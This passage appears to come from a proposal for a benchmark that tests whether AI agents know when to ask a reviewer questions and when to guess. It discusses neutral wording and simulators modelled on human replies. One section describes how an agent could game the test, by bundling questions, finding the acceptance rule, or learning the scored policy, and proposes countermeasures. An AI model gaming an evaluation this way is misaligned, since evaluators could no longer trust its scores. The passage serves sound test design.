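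This critic also tests whether agents notice when asking is pointless. Suppose half the critics can help and the agent can't tell which. An agent that asks one question, then guesses if the critic can't answer, loses 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.5 for guessing alone. An agent that asks a useless critic four questions loses 11.5. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) offers two intermediate cases, an answerer that may reply "not sure" and one that gives truthful answers chosen to leave as many possibilities open as it can.

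The wording of the instructions alone could decide the result, so the main version should describe submitting and asking in equally neutral terms, with one sentence for each and the order switched in half of the runs. A second version could recommend asking, to measure the effect of encouragement. The developers should also set the same task in other contexts, such as a nurse roster or a delivery plan. When Fan and colleagues reworded their games this way, for example by turning points in a graph into patients in a contact network, success rates fell moderately even though the logic was the same.

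Finally, some runs should use replies modelled on people. In the simulator that Tang and colleagues built from their human sessions, a program first picks the operator's reaction, using the rates at which participants accepted, rejected, hinted or corrected. A language model then selects the facts the agent asked about, and a second call to the model writes a reply of typical human length. The simulator's replies differed from 321 human replies about half as much as an ordinary simulator's did, across 11 measures such as length and the number of facts disclosed. About 1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

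More realistic replies don't make a test harder on every measure. On 24 tasks with the same planning agent, 20 final plans were optimal with the realistic simulator and 17 with the ordinary one, but the average loss was slightly higher with the realistic simulator because one more plan was impossible to carry out. Each simulator ran only once per task, so these differences could be due to chance. The proposed test should also base its penalty for asking a question on data from people, for example by timing how long reviewers take to answer a question and to check a file.

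### How an agent could game the test

An agent could pack several questions into one message so that they count as one. The critic should answer each message with a single yes or no, and ask the agent to rephrase any message that needs more than one answer. "Is it one of these eight files?" is fair because it has one answer. The acceptance rule must also stay outside the agent's working environment so the agent can't find it without asking.

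A model trained on many versions of the test could also learn the best policy for 16 files, even though drawing a new combination for each run prevents it from memorizing the answers. Varying the number of settings, the prices and the critic's reliability would make that harder.

Stating the prices allows an exact score, but it also makes the task look like a puzzle, and a strong model may calculate the right number of questions without being any more inclined to ask a real reviewer. A second version should therefore omit the prices and the list of options, and say only that the reviewer is busy or has time to talk. Nobody can calculate the exact best policy for that version, but developers could still count repeats and see when agents first ask. If an agent asks after the first rejection in the puzzle but sends five patches in the second version whether or not the reviewer is busy, its puzzle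 score is a poor guide to how it will behave at work.
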